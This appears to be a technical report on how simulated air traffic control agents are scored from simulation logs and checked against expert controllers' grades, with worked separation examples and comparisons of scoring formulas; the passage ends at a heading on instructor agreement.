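# Scoring automated air traffic control from simulation logs, and what live use would require

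## Air traffic control, its automation and what a simulation log records

Air traffic control is the work of keeping aircraft safely apart and moving in good order in controlled airspace. Licensed human controllers watch a radar display and tell pilots by radio where to turn and how high to fly. For more than fifty years, researchers have tried to write software that could make some of these decisions. They mostly judge it in simulators, where the software controls imaginary aircraft and the simulator records what happens. They then compute a score from that record.

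Much of the published evidence on such scores comes from Project Bluebird, a British research programme run by NATS (the company that provides air traffic control in the UK), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. NATS says the aim is software that could in future help and potentially advise controllers. The programme's main tool is a digital twin, a simulator built from, and checked against, data from a particular real airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The twin reproduces the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, where aircraft climb, cruise and descend between airports. Controllers in airport towers handle runways separately.

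### Sectors, clearances and separation

A sector is a block of airspace controlled by one controller or a small team. The London centre has 32 basic sectors and merges them when traffic is light, so 5 to 15 merged sectors are usually active. Each has one tactical controller, who instructs the aircraft, and often a planner, who arranges with neighbouring sectors how traffic will cross the boundary. Sectors differ considerably, and *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a study based on observation in two British operations rooms, notes that a controller has to train and qualify on a specific sector before controlling it. Similarly, a score from a single artificial sector may not show how well an agent (software that chooses or proposes instructions to aircraft, by any method) would perform in other sectors.

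A clearance is an instruction to an aircraft, such as a new heading, level or speed. The British twin accepts eleven kinds. Four set the direction of flight, for example "fly direct to this waypoint" or "turn left by so many degrees". Three set a level, two set a speed and one changes the rate of climb or descent. The last tells the pilot to switch to the next sector's frequency. Controllers give heights as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 300 is roughly 30,000 feet.

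Before an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, controllers of the two sectors agree on the level, point and estimated time at which it will cross. They call this agreement a coordination. Some coordinations follow from standing rules for a route, and controllers negotiate others as traffic develops. Much of the job's difficulty comes from aircraft that enter a sector at one level and have to leave it at another, with other aircraft in between.

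In the examples used throughout this report, two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A loss of separation occurs only when both distances fall below the minimum at once. Two aircraft that cross at the same spot on the map are therefore properly separated if one is 1,000 feet above the other, and so are two aircraft at the same level 6 nautical miles apart.

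Controllers hold themselves to more than that. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at flight level 300, and another, at 260, has to climb to 340 across its path. The controller could clear the second aircraft straight to 340, because a prediction shows it passing 8 miles behind the first. Or the controller could clear it to 290 and give the rest of the climb once the two have crossed. Both may work, but the first clearance depends on the wind, the rate of climb and how promptly the pilot responds, whereas the second keeps 1,000 feet between the aircraft even if the radio fails a moment later. The second clearance provides ensured separation, which means that the aircraft stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction and performance varies. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATS teaches this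 fail-safe way of working from the first course onwards.

### What software does now, and what an agent would add

Procter and Rouncefield observe that nobody could manage today's air traffic without software. The tools at a controller's desk predict where aircraft will go and flag pairs that may come too close. In upper airspace, they base this on the clearances already issued. Separate systems, called safety nets, warn of imminent danger. One of these, the ground-based short-term conflict alert, has been in use for decades. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation in August 2026, a controller recalled that colleagues were nervous when it arrived, then came to trust it and learned the minority of situations in which it was wrong.

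All of these leave the controller to decide what to do about the problem. The widely used exception is the cockpit collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend, as Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* explains. It is a last resort for two aircraft already in danger of colliding and is not used to manage a sector.

An agent would also choose the clearances, deciding which aircraft to move, how and when, while getting every aircraft to its agreed exit level. In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work at NATS, wrote that no system in operation anywhere automated this decision. They named ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, as the closest candidate. EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht handles upper airspace. Its undated *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would show the controller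 the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

In the rest of 2026, new automation has mostly supported controllers' decisions rather than made them. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that the American SMART tool, which gives advice on congestion and rerouting, is spreading from Washington to all 22 US control centres. In Britain, Procter and Rouncefield wrote in November that the details of how agents might be deployed "remain unspecified". They sketch two possibilities. In one, the agent controls the sector while a controller supervises and steps in when a proposed action looks wrong. In the other, the controller stays in charge and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. Olivia Nunez's slides for an International Civil Aviation Organization workshop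 present a longer-range European vision for 2045, in which software issues routine clearances and sends them to the aircraft by data link.

So the scores discussed here are for research software. Pepper and colleagues say that agents are already nearing human performance in routine simulated scenarios, but they also call certified operational use "a significant long-term challenge". Both statements can be true, largely because it is unresolved what simulated performance proves.

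### Kinds of agent

Four approaches account for most current work.

A rules-based agent follows instructions its designers wrote in advance, usually after long conversations with controllers. Bluebird's example is Hawk, a decision tree with one set of rules for resolving conflicts and another for shortening routes.

An optimisation-based agent searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on safety and efficiency. Falcon, also from Bluebird, represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels, then adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm until the plan is safe and meets the required exit conditions.

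A reinforcement learning agent starts without a plan or rules and learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trains such an agent in an artificial Bluebird sector and bases the reward on the simulator's state after each action.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces instructions as text. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine of them play the controller in the transcript of a light aircraft's flight around San Francisco Bay. The models reliably sounded like controllers, but the operational content of their responses fell short. Other researchers train language models on simulator data for narrower jobs. For example, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026)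 describes training them to keep small drones apart.

Each approach has a characteristic weakness, and *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes those of the first three. Rules are easy to follow, but a standard manoeuvre that solves one conflict can create a worse one further along. Optimisers can satisfy every constraint and still produce paths that look erratic to a controller. Learned policies are hard to inspect, and some issue so many small corrections that no pilot could follow them by voice radio. Kent and colleagues' design, Mallard, is a hybrid that takes its manoeuvres from a library of controllers' strategies and tests each one in a simulation before issuing it.

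These differences affect scoring. Counting clearances will identify an agent that keeps issuing needless ones, but not one that issues a few well-spaced clearances for bad reasons.

### What a log contains

A simulation log is the time-stamped record of aircraft states, clearances and other events in a simulated run. Pepper and colleagues state that their twin logs all system states, which is enough to play a whole scenario back. For scoring, the useful parts are these:

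| Part of the log | What it holds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft states | Position, level, heading and speed | Each radar update, about every 6 seconds |
| Clearances | The aircraft, the instruction and its value | At the moment of issue |
| Flight plans | Aircraft type, departure, destination, route, requested levels and speeds | Known in advance |
| Coordinations | Agreed transfer level, point and estimated time | When sectors make or change an agreement |
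| Control | Which sector is responsible for each aircraft | At each handover |
| Wind | The forecast given to the agent, and the wind that actually moves the aircraft | Varies with the source of the weather data |
| Agent's plan | Intended manoeuvres and paths | Only if the agent supplies it |

An aircraft travels fairly far in the six seconds between updates, although the interval is short for a person watching a screen. At 450 knots, an airliner covers three quarters of a nautical mile in that time, and the distance between two airliners flying head-on at that speed shrinks by 1.5 nautical miles. A half-hour run yields about 300 positions for an aircraft that is present throughout.

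An aircraft responds to a clearance some time after it is issued. In the British twin, the agent sends clearances to the simulator through a software interface instead of by radio, and a simple simulated pilot acts on them after a realistic delay. Researchers can also set the pilot to misunderstand an instruction. A scorer therefore needs both the clearance and the aircraft's subsequent track to tell whether a late turn was the agent's fault.

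The agent receives a wind forecast but not the "true" wind that drives the simulated aircraft. Whoever scores the run afterwards may have both. The true wind can make a clearance that was sensible on the forecast turn out badly, or a careless one turn out well, so the scorer has to decide whether to judge the decision or its result.

A log can record a plan only if the agent makes one. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) explains that Falcon works out a plan for every aircraft and can display it, but Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance. Controllers watching Hawk could only infer from its past clearances whether it behaved as if it had a plan, and anyone who scores Hawk on planning has to do the same.

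A good log also makes it possible to repeat a run. Pepper and colleagues took logs from NATS' training college, placed the aircraft at their recorded starting positions, issued the same clearances at the recorded times and compared the resulting tracks at every radar update. If the simulator draws aircraft performance at random, as the British twin does for real-world traffic, an exact repeat also requires the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws.

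Someone without access to NATS' data can still produce simpler logs with *bluebird-gymnasium*, BluebirdATC's software package for training agents. The package includes five sectors in which to run the agents.

### Offline scores and live scores

An offline score is calculated from a log, outside live operation and usually after the run has ended. A live score changes during real operation, uses only what is known at that moment, and arrives soon enough for someone to act on it.

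The closest point of approach is the moment and distance at which two aircraft on given paths are nearest to each other. After a simulation run, the scorer can find it in the recorded positions. During live control, software has to predict it, and the prediction can be wrong.

The large advantage of offline scoring is volume, because fast-time simulation runs faster than real time. Pepper and colleagues give speeds of about 10 times real time for the whole London airspace, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. At 50 times, a half-hour run takes 36 seconds. A thousand such runs, one after another, cover 500 hours of traffic in ten hours, more than any programme of live trials could collect in that time.

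The British twin computes its metrics "at runtime", meaning while the simulated aircraft are still flying, so a score may rise on screen as an agent works. This can be confused with live scoring, but the score still describes a simulation and needs no live radar data.

The twin can take a live feed and show current traffic with little delay. But once an aircraft enters a sector that an agent controls, the twin generates its motion until the aircraft leaves the airspace. From that point, the simulated flight may diverge from the real one with the same callsign. Aerospace America has reported plans for a 2026 Bluebird experiment in which an agent would receive real-time information about aircraft. A score from such an experiment could still describe flights that never took place.

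An agent can also use simulation to make its decisions, which is easily mistaken for scoring. Mallard is designed to simulate up to an hour ahead every few seconds, including cases in which an aircraft loses radio contact for 15 minutes, and to reject any plan that fails. If the simulator has the climb rates wrong, Mallard will choose bad plans, and those plans may well receive good offline scores if the scores are computed in the same simulator.

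Suppose an agent completes a thousand simulated half-hours with no loss of separation and every aircraft at its agreed exit level. What can we conclude from this score?

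## Computing a score from a simulation log

A result such as "no loss of separation" comes from applying a rule to a file of aircraft positions, and two people who apply slightly different rules to the same file can get different results. Computing a score has four steps: cleaning and aligning the log, detecting events such as losses of separation, computing a metric from each kind of event, and combining the metrics.

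*The Federal Aviation Administration's Radar Training Facility and Employee Selection and Training* (Boone, Van Buskirk and Steen, 1980) traces the metrics to the 1950s, when a US government laboratory in Indianapolis imitated radar echoes by moving spots of light across a screen. Researchers there counted separation violations, delayed aircraft and radio messages. By 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had built a training facility in Oklahoma City where a computer recorded every action in an exercise and analysed the recording afterwards. Its 35 measures included conflicts, delays, completed flights, handoffs and changes of height, heading and speed. The British digital twin's metrics are similar. Pepper and colleagues list losses of separation, "assured-safety indicators", fuel consumption, an inefficiency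 score, compliance with coordinations and the number of clearances.

Boone and colleagues also tried 20 such measures on 48 students. Each student worked through five exercises of rising difficulty while the computer recorded the run and an instructor watched and marked errors. Fitting the computer's measures to the instructors' error scores gave a multiple correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is fairly weak support for the measures, because 20 measures fitted to so few students will match partly by chance. The computer was clearly more consistent, since the same recording always yields the same numbers. But Boone and colleagues added that their study did not establish the measures' validity, so a consistent score could still be a poor guide to who controls traffic well.

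### Cleaning and aligning the log

Logs usually record positions as latitude and longitude, heights as flight levels and speeds in knots. The scorer converts these to one set of units, here nautical miles east and north of a fixed point, feet, and minutes. It must also handle duplicate and missing radar updates. Every position needs a label for the responsible sector, because the agent did not cause a conflict that already existed when two aircraft entered the sector. Coordinations need their times as well, because sectors can agree a new exit level partway through a run.

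Small timing errors can noticeably change the computed distance between two aircraft. The example used from here on has two aircraft, A and B. B flies north at 480 knots, level at 30,000 ft. A flies east at the same speed, starting 40 miles west and 46 miles north of B, and climbs from 27,000 ft towards 34,000 ft. On these paths they pass 4.24 miles apart, as worked out below. If the time stamps on A's positions are wrong by one radar update, or six seconds, A covers 0.8 miles in that time and the computed distance becomes 3.68 or 4.81 miles, depending on the direction of the error. If the true distance had been 5.2 miles, the same error could have produced a false loss of separation.

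### Finding losses of separation

Write r for A's position relative to B and v for A's velocity relative to B. With east first and north second, r = (−40, 46) miles. A moves east at 8 miles a minute and B moves north at 8 miles a minute, so v = (8, −8). If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, their relative position after t minutes is r + vt. The square of the distance between them is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². Plotted against time this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the time of the closest point of approach:

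t* = −(r·v)/|v|²

Here r·v = (−40 × 8) + (46 × −8) = −688, and |v|² = 64 + 64 = 128, so t* = 688/128 = 5.375 minutes. At that time the relative position is (3, 3), and the distance is √18, or 4.24 miles. If t* is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart. If v is zero, the distance between them stays constant and the formula does not apply.

The aircraft are less than 5 miles apart, and so without lateral separation, for √(25 − 18)/√128 = 0.23 minutes on either side of the closest approach, from 5.14 to 5.61 minutes. Measuring the distance only when A crosses B's track would wrongly pass the pair, because A crosses after exactly 5 minutes, when B is still 6 miles to the south.

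Whether this counts as a loss of separation depends on how fast A climbs. At 1,200 ft per minute, A has reached about 33,170 ft after 5.14 minutes. It is more than 3,000 ft above B, and the log shows no loss. At 700 ft per minute A has only reached about 30,600 ft, some 600 ft above B, and the log shows a loss. The dividing line is about 778 ft per minute, because A needs to gain 4,000 ft in 5.14 minutes. (Below about 357 ft per minute A would be safe again, still more than 1,000 ft beneath B when they pass.)

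The scorer has to check the heights throughout the 28 seconds in which the aircraft are within 5 miles of each other. A, climbing at 760 ft per minute, is only about 907 ft above B when the distance first falls below 5 miles, which is a loss of separation. A check only at the closest point of approach would miss this, because A is 1,085 ft above B by then.

Tracks bend, so the scorer applies the formula separately to each six-second interval, treating the tracks as straight within it. If t* falls outside the interval, the aircraft are closest at one of its ends. Comparing positions only at the updates is easier and usually good enough, but it can miss a brief loss of separation. At this pair's relative speed, two aircraft could pass 4.98 miles apart but be 5.01 miles apart at the updates just before and after.

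Next, the scorer groups consecutive breaches into events. At 700 ft per minute, the aircraft in the example breach the minima at about five consecutive updates. This is one loss of separation lasting 28 seconds, but a program that counts updates would report five losses. A useful record of the event includes its start, duration and severity.

One way to measure severity is the share of the required separation that the aircraft kept. At each moment, this share is the lateral distance divided by 5 miles or the vertical distance divided by 1,000 ft, whichever is larger, since either kind of separation is enough. The lowest share during the event is its score. In the slow climb, the score is 85%, reached at the closest point of approach. The FAA has used a similar measure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA's mildest category of error was a "proximity event", in which the aircraft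 kept at least 90% of the required separation either horizontally or vertically, and the more severe categories were low, moderate and high risk. The slow climb would fall just outside the mildest category.

*ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for training controllers, developed within Singapore's air force, with minima of 3 miles and 500 ft. It states that the simulator detects a violation "when either minimum is not satisfied". Taken literally, this would penalise the fast climb when A passes through B's level after two and a half minutes, although the aircraft are then 33 miles apart. The software may well apply the usual rule, which requires both distances to be too small at once, but anyone who implemented the published sentence would log many false alarms.

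### Testing whether separation was ensured

The fast climb shows no loss of separation, but it was safe only because A happened to climb briskly. Holding A at 29,000 ft until the two aircraft had passed would have ensured separation. To catch this difference, a scorer has to examine what each clearance allowed to happen as well as what did happen.

A simple test uses only the cleared levels. After the clearance to 34,000 ft, A may be anywhere between 27,000 and 34,000 ft. Separation is not ensured, because that range includes B's level and the two paths come within 5 miles of each other. After a clearance to 29,000 ft, separation is ensured, because A's range stops 1,000 ft below B. This test doesn't require a model of how aircraft climb, but it is strict and would fail even a climb through B's level with half an hour to spare.

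Alternatively, the scorer can take the state of the sector just after a clearance and simulate it forward many times with no further instructions, varying the conditions that are uncertain. Mallard's built-in simulation is a check of this kind. Kent and colleagues designed it to sample different winds, aircraft performance and pilot delays, and it also includes aircraft due to enter the sector within 15 minutes. The same check works on a finished log.

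In the example, suppose the scorer spreads A's climb rate evenly between 500 and 1,500 ft per minute. Copies that climb slower than 778 ft per minute lose separation, so 28% of all copies fail. Pilot delay can also cause a loss of separation. At 1,200 ft per minute, a climb that starts two minutes late leaves A only about 770 ft above B when the distance between them falls below 5 miles. The share of failures is more informative than a yes-or-no result, but it depends on the spread the scorer chose. With rates between 1,000 and 1,500 ft per minute and a prompt pilot, no copies fail. The range should therefore come from recorded flights of that aircraft type, and the scorer should publish it with the result.

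A clearance that leaves exactly 1,000 ft between aircraft can trigger a false loss of separation if the simulator adds noise to the reported heights. For example, aircraft A may appear at 29,100 ft for one update. A small tolerance for aircraft in level flight solves this, provided the scorer sets the tolerance before looking at any agent's results.

### Exit levels, clearances and efficiency

To measure exit-level compliance, the scorer compares each aircraft's level with the agreed level when it passes to the next sector. Compliance is the share of aircraft that match, so if 18 of 20 aircraft leave at the right level, it is 90%. The scorer should exclude aircraft still in the sector when the run stops from both counts. Otherwise, an agent could improve its result by leaving the difficult ones until the end. The scorer should check the agreed crossing point and time separately.

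Clearances are easy to count once the scorer has decided whether "turn left and climb" is one clearance or two. A low count is not necessarily good, because a system that does nothing also has a low count.

The scorer has to estimate fuel burn because radar does not measure it. It takes each aircraft's fuel flow from a performance model, multiplies it by the time between updates and adds up the results. The British twin's performance model takes figures for each aircraft type from EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data and adjusts them using recorded flights. An aircraft's true weight is usually unknown, so a comparison of two agents on the same traffic, with the same assumed weights, is more reliable than either agent's total.

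The British 3D Inefficiency Score, or 3Di, compares the path an aircraft flew with a more direct route and with a smooth climb and descent. A higher score means a less efficient flight. Extra miles raise the score, and so does time spent level below the cruising height that the airline asked for. Both fuel and 3Di need a baseline, because some sectors force every aircraft to take a detour. Boone and colleagues' list already included a baseline of this kind, pairing each aircraft's actual time in the system with the ideal time from its flight plan.

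The table below shows the example's results on several of these metrics. In the third column, the controller first clears A to 29,000 ft, then clears it for the rest of the climb as soon as the two aircraft are 5 miles apart again.

| Metric | Straight to 34,000 ft, climbing at 1,200 ft/min | Straight to 34,000 ft, climbing at 700 ft/min | Held at 29,000 ft, climbing at 1,200 ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|
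| Losses of separation | 0 | 1, lasting 28 seconds | 0 |
| Vertical distance when lateral separation ends | About 3,170 ft | About 600 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Separation ensured | No | No | Yes |
| Clearances to A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A reaches 34,000 ft after | 5.8 minutes | 10 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The runs in the first and third columns both avoid a loss of separation. The safer method uses one more clearance and keeps A low for four extra minutes, which burns more fuel and raises its 3Di score. It could also fail on exit level. If the sector ends 70 miles along A's path, A gets there after 8.75 minutes at about 32,800 ft, still climbing. A good controller would have anticipated this and arranged a different exit level with the next sector, or turned one of the aircraft. But without a metric for ensured separation, the riskier clearance scores as well or better on every number in the log.

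### Adding up penalties

People who compare agents usually want a single number, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum. ASTRA's final score for a trainee is

S = 100 − Σ wᵢPᵢ

where Pᵢ is the penalty on a metric and wᵢ is that metric's weight. There are five metrics. Accuracy, brevity and completeness concern the trainee's radio messages, and the other two are safe separation and keeping aircraft on their routes. Separation penalties come in three sizes, for a near miss, a major breach and a critical breach, and the trainee has a set time to correct a problem before losing any points. Chew and colleagues say that safety and correctness carry more weight, without giving the values. Their published tests compare the three speech metrics with labelled grades. They do not test the separation metric or the total, so there is no evidence yet on whether a high S means good control.

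The weakness of any such sum is that good results in one area can offset bad results in another. The FAA Academy encountered this problem about twenty years ago. Hubbard (2006), in *ATC Best Practices*, describes SIGNAL, a program the academy adapted to score experienced controllers as they lined up aircraft for a single runway. In a 30-minute session, they gained points for landing aircraft and lost points for separation errors, procedural errors and incorrect radio phrases. The program also measured wasted space between aircraft on the final approach. A perfect computer-generated run landed 21 aircraft and scored 321.

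Four controllers took the first course, and each completed one scored run before practice and one after. One controller scored 250 before practice, despite a separation error. After practice, two of the others scored 206 and 240 with no separation errors. Hubbard attributes the difference between a great score and an average one to procedural errors, such as turning an aircraft on to the approach at too sharp an angle. Those are real faults, but a reader who saw only the totals would wrongly pick the run that scored 250 as the safest.

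The same thing happens in a numerical example with an agent. Suppose run X is quick and tidy except for the slow climb, which causes one loss of separation. In run Y, the agent ensures separation throughout but uses more fuel and issues more clearances, and one aircraft in five misses its exit level. Each penalty is out of 100. The scorer treats the loss in run X as mild because the aircraft kept 85% of the required distance, and gives it a penalty of 30.

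| Component | Weight | Penalty in run X | Penalty in run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.4 | 30 | 0 |
| Exit levels | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
| Fuel and route | 0.2 | 5 | 40 |
| Clearances | 0.2 | 5 | 40 |
| **Score** | | **86** | **80** |

Run X scores best, although separation has twice the weight of any other component. An agent trained on this score would learn to control traffic as in run X.

A larger separation weight helps, but it has to be above 0.77 to guarantee that a run with a mild loss scores below a run without one. This is because 30 times the separation weight has to exceed 100 times the sum of the other weights. Differences between safe runs then have to fit into the remaining 23 points, so the score is not much use for choosing between two safe agents.

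### Scoring errors by their consequences

The best published comparison of combining rules comes from a related problem, scoring language models that interpret air traffic radio messages. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on transcripts of about 1,000 messages recorded on the ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025. For each message, the models had to report the speaker, the type of action (hold, taxi, give way and so on) and details such as the callsign, taxiway or runway. They were given instructions but no training for the task.

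Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it would matter to miss each kind of detail. Their average ratings became weights, from 1.00 for a callsign and 0.95 for a runway down to 0.05 for a greeting. The risk score for a message is the total weight of the details the model got right, divided by the total weight of all the details the action requires. Despite the name, a higher risk score is better. If the model gets the type of action wrong, the score falls by a further 20% for a low-risk action, 60% for a medium-risk action and 100% for a high-risk action, such as an instruction to taxi.

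The conventional measure for such tasks is macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over all categories, weighting each equally. Some models did well on this measure, such as Qwen3-Max, which reached 0.83 for picking out details, but its risk score was 0.52. The highest risk score was 0.69, from Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models have appeared since, so these numbers are useful mainly as evidence about scoring.

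GPT-5.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.75 for the details that its actions required. Applying the controllers' importance weights to those details raised the score to 0.88, and deducting points for the wrong type of action then lowered it to 0.68. The deduction therefore explains why the risk score is lower than the macro-F1. This gap does not by itself show that the risk score is the better measure, because any harder test gives lower scores.

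The risk score, too, lets correct details offset wrong ones. An instruction to give way must include a callsign (weight 1.00) and the vehicle to give way to (weight 0.65). A model that gets the callsign right but omits the vehicle scores 1.00/1.65, or 0.61, for an instruction that nobody could follow safely. Chang and colleagues therefore also computed a strict score, in which any error in the action or a critical detail gives zero for that message. GPT-5.1 had the highest strict score, 0.42, and most models scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

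*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, addressed both problems. It tested eight models on 500 messages from American and European recordings, which five controllers had labelled by hand. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated the severity of different errors, and the researchers turned these ratings into weights. They compared two ways of combining the details of an instruction. In both, mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered detail i and 0 if it did not.

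Linear score = Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ

Geometric score = exp(Σwᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σwᵢ)

The constant ε, set to 0.00001, is needed because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The geometric score behaves more like a product than a sum, so one missing part lowers the whole score a lot. The score is therefore "non-compensatory", meaning that success on the other parts cannot make up for the failure.

One example is a message that tells an aircraft to turn to heading 240 and contact the tower on a given frequency. The callsign has weight 1.0, the heading 0.8, the frequency 0.4 and the name of the controller's unit 0.2. A model that misses only the heading gets a linear score of 0.667 and a geometric score of 0.021. If it misses only the frequency, the scores are 0.83 and about 0.15.

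Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were, to test which score was closer to expert opinion. The correlation with their ratings was 0.44 for F1, 0.59 for the linear score and 0.68 for the geometric score. When controllers chose between two outputs, the geometric score agreed with them 76% of the time and the linear score 64%. This is better evidence than the gap in the first study, because the ratings don't depend on the formula. The agreement is still only moderate, since a correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ratings.

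In the study's sensitivity checks, giving every detail the same weight hardly changed the results. The best model, GPT-5.4, went from 0.541 to 0.530. Changing the list of required details mattered much more. The same model rose to 0.713 when conditions such as "after passing" a certain waypoint became optional. A team designing a score for an agent should therefore settle what a run must contain to count as acceptable before spending long on weights, which may matter less.

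I would be more cautious about ε.

Chang and colleagues report that changing ε over four orders of magnitude left their models' scores the same. Under their formula, though, the score for a single message does depend on ε. The missed frequency above scores about 0.15, but would score 0.32 with ε at 0.001 and 0.07 with ε at 0.0000001. Anyone who adopts the formula should fix ε in advance and report it.

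A single score can leave out large differences between models, as a second task in the same study shows. The researchers wrote 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which the pilot repeats an instruction, put controlled errors into most of them, and had the models judge how dangerous each readback was. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost identical geometric scores on the first task, 0.338 and 0.343, but GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 46% of readbacks and Qwen-Plus in 5%. The set contains equal numbers of each type of readback, so these percentages do not predict how often either model would make such mistakes on a real radio frequency.

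### Failure gates and results from many runs

A geometric score can still rank run X, which had a loss of separation, above run Y. With the penalties converted to scores out of 1, run X has 0.70 for separation and run Y has 1.00. Combining the scores geometrically with the same weights gives run X 0.85 and run Y 0.78. The language study's formula was severe because it scored each detail as either right or wrong. If separation is scored the same way, run X gets 0 for it, and its geometric score drops to about 0.01.

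At that point a hard failure gate is simpler. The scorer lists the events that no other result can make up for, and any run that contains one of them fails. Run X fails, and run Y passes with a score of 80. The gate is easy to explain, and nobody has to decide how many kilograms of fuel are worth one loss of separation.

Gates have drawbacks too. Two aircraft that come within 4.98 miles of each other fail, while two that come no closer than 5.01 miles do not, so the cleaning and timing of the log matter most near the threshold. Gates also cannot rank agents that all fail. When the Changi study replaced clean transcripts with the output of five speech recognition systems, the strict score was 0.00 with all five. The risk score fell from 0.45 to between 0.01 and 0.07, which at least showed that one recogniser was worse than the rest. A developer improving a poor agent needs a graded score,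 while someone deciding whether to accept an agent needs the gate, so it makes sense to compute both and keep them separate.

Averaging scores over many runs can hide a failure that the gate caught in a single run. If 999 runs score 80 and one fails with a score of 0, the average is 79.92, which rounds to 80. A report should therefore give the number of failed runs alongside the average, with the duration and severity of each loss of separation. It should also give the hours of traffic, since an agent that handles three aircraft at a time has far fewer chances to fail than one that handles fifteen.

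Some judgements can't be made with any of these rules. In Hubbard's example, a controller who has the situation well under control deliberately lets the distance between two aircraft on final approach fall to 2.7 miles, where the rule is 3. SIGNAL could measure the distance, but an expert had to explain "why or how" it came about, and the academy continued to use experts' opinions alongside the computer's score.

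The opposite case is more worrying for someone who has only a log. In each of the thousand half-hours, the agent could clear an aircraft straight through another's level, as with A and B, and every one of those aircraft could happen to climb quickly. The log would then show no losses of separation and every aircraft at its agreed exit level. Only the check for ensured separation would detect the thousand clearances that depended on a good rate of climb.

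## Checking the score against expert controllers

Every weight and gate in a score depends on a judgement about good controlling, such as whether a clearance is a fault because it relied on a good rate of climb. A scorer can test these judgements by asking several controller instructors to grade the same recorded runs without conferring. The scorer then measures how well the instructors agree with each other and compares the computed score with their grades.

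Agreement among the experts comes first because it limits how closely any score can match their judgments. If two instructors rank the same runs in opposite orders, a score that matches one ranking must contradict the other.

Project Bluebird has published grades for two of its agents and a study of how well instructors agree. It has largely left comparing grades with computed scores to future work, so the best evidence on that comparison is from the United States and is more than twenty years old.

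### Machine Basic Training

Carvell and colleagues call their assessment Machine Basic Training. It copies the first course NATS gives new trainee controllers, which lasts five months. Trainees study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom, and do about 30 exercises on a simulator. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector designed to be awkward. Staff play the pilots and answer by voice, while the trainee watches the radar and writes each instruction on a paper strip. Instructors grade every exercise on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Human factors includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

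Unlike an assessment invented by researchers, the course has a legal basis. A UK regulation sets out what controllers must learn, the Civil Aviation Authority adds detail, and an internal NATS document specifies how each learning objective is taught and assessed. Practical exercises can assess 39 of the objectives, such as "Identify separation problems". Written and oral exams cover the rest.

Carvell and colleagues spent a year, including 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, deciding which controller competencies to assess in automated agents. They kept four and left out communication and human factors. Their published list divides the work more finely, into 64 behaviours. Agents are fully assessed on 39 of these, partially on three and not at all on 22.

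| Competency | What instructors look for | Examples of what they leave out for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay separated, and would do so without further instructions | Warning pilots about nearby traffic |
| Controlling | Accurate headings, timely climbs and descents, allowance for aircraft performance | Confirming the identity of arriving aircraft |
| Planning | Early detection of conflicts, preparation for later traffic | Keeping the flight strips up to date |
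| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed | Resolving conflicts by negotiating with other sectors |

Some of these omissions make the task easier than the human course. The digital twin accepts several clearances at once, whereas a trainee has to speak them one at a time and check each pilot's readback. An agent is therefore not penalized for needing six clearances in ten seconds. Exit levels are fixed in advance, and researchers can switch off the wind for an agent that cannot allow for it.

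Agents may practise on about 30 exercises as often as their designers like. The test exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. In an assessment, the agent controls three test exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades each competency on a four-point scale:

- Fully achieved.
- Mostly achieved, with minor errors.
- Partly achieved, with significant errors and cause for concern.
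- Not achieved, with major errors or no sign of technique.

A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all of them to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but making the same error several times may, because it suggests a flaw in technique. A weighted sum can't make this distinction because it treats six errors of one kind the same as six unrelated errors of the same size.

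NATS owns the exercises and does not publish them, which keeps the test hidden but prevents outsiders from repeating it. Other researchers can compare agents in Project Bluebird's open-source *BluebirdATC*, but they would still have to find their own instructors.

### How well instructors agree

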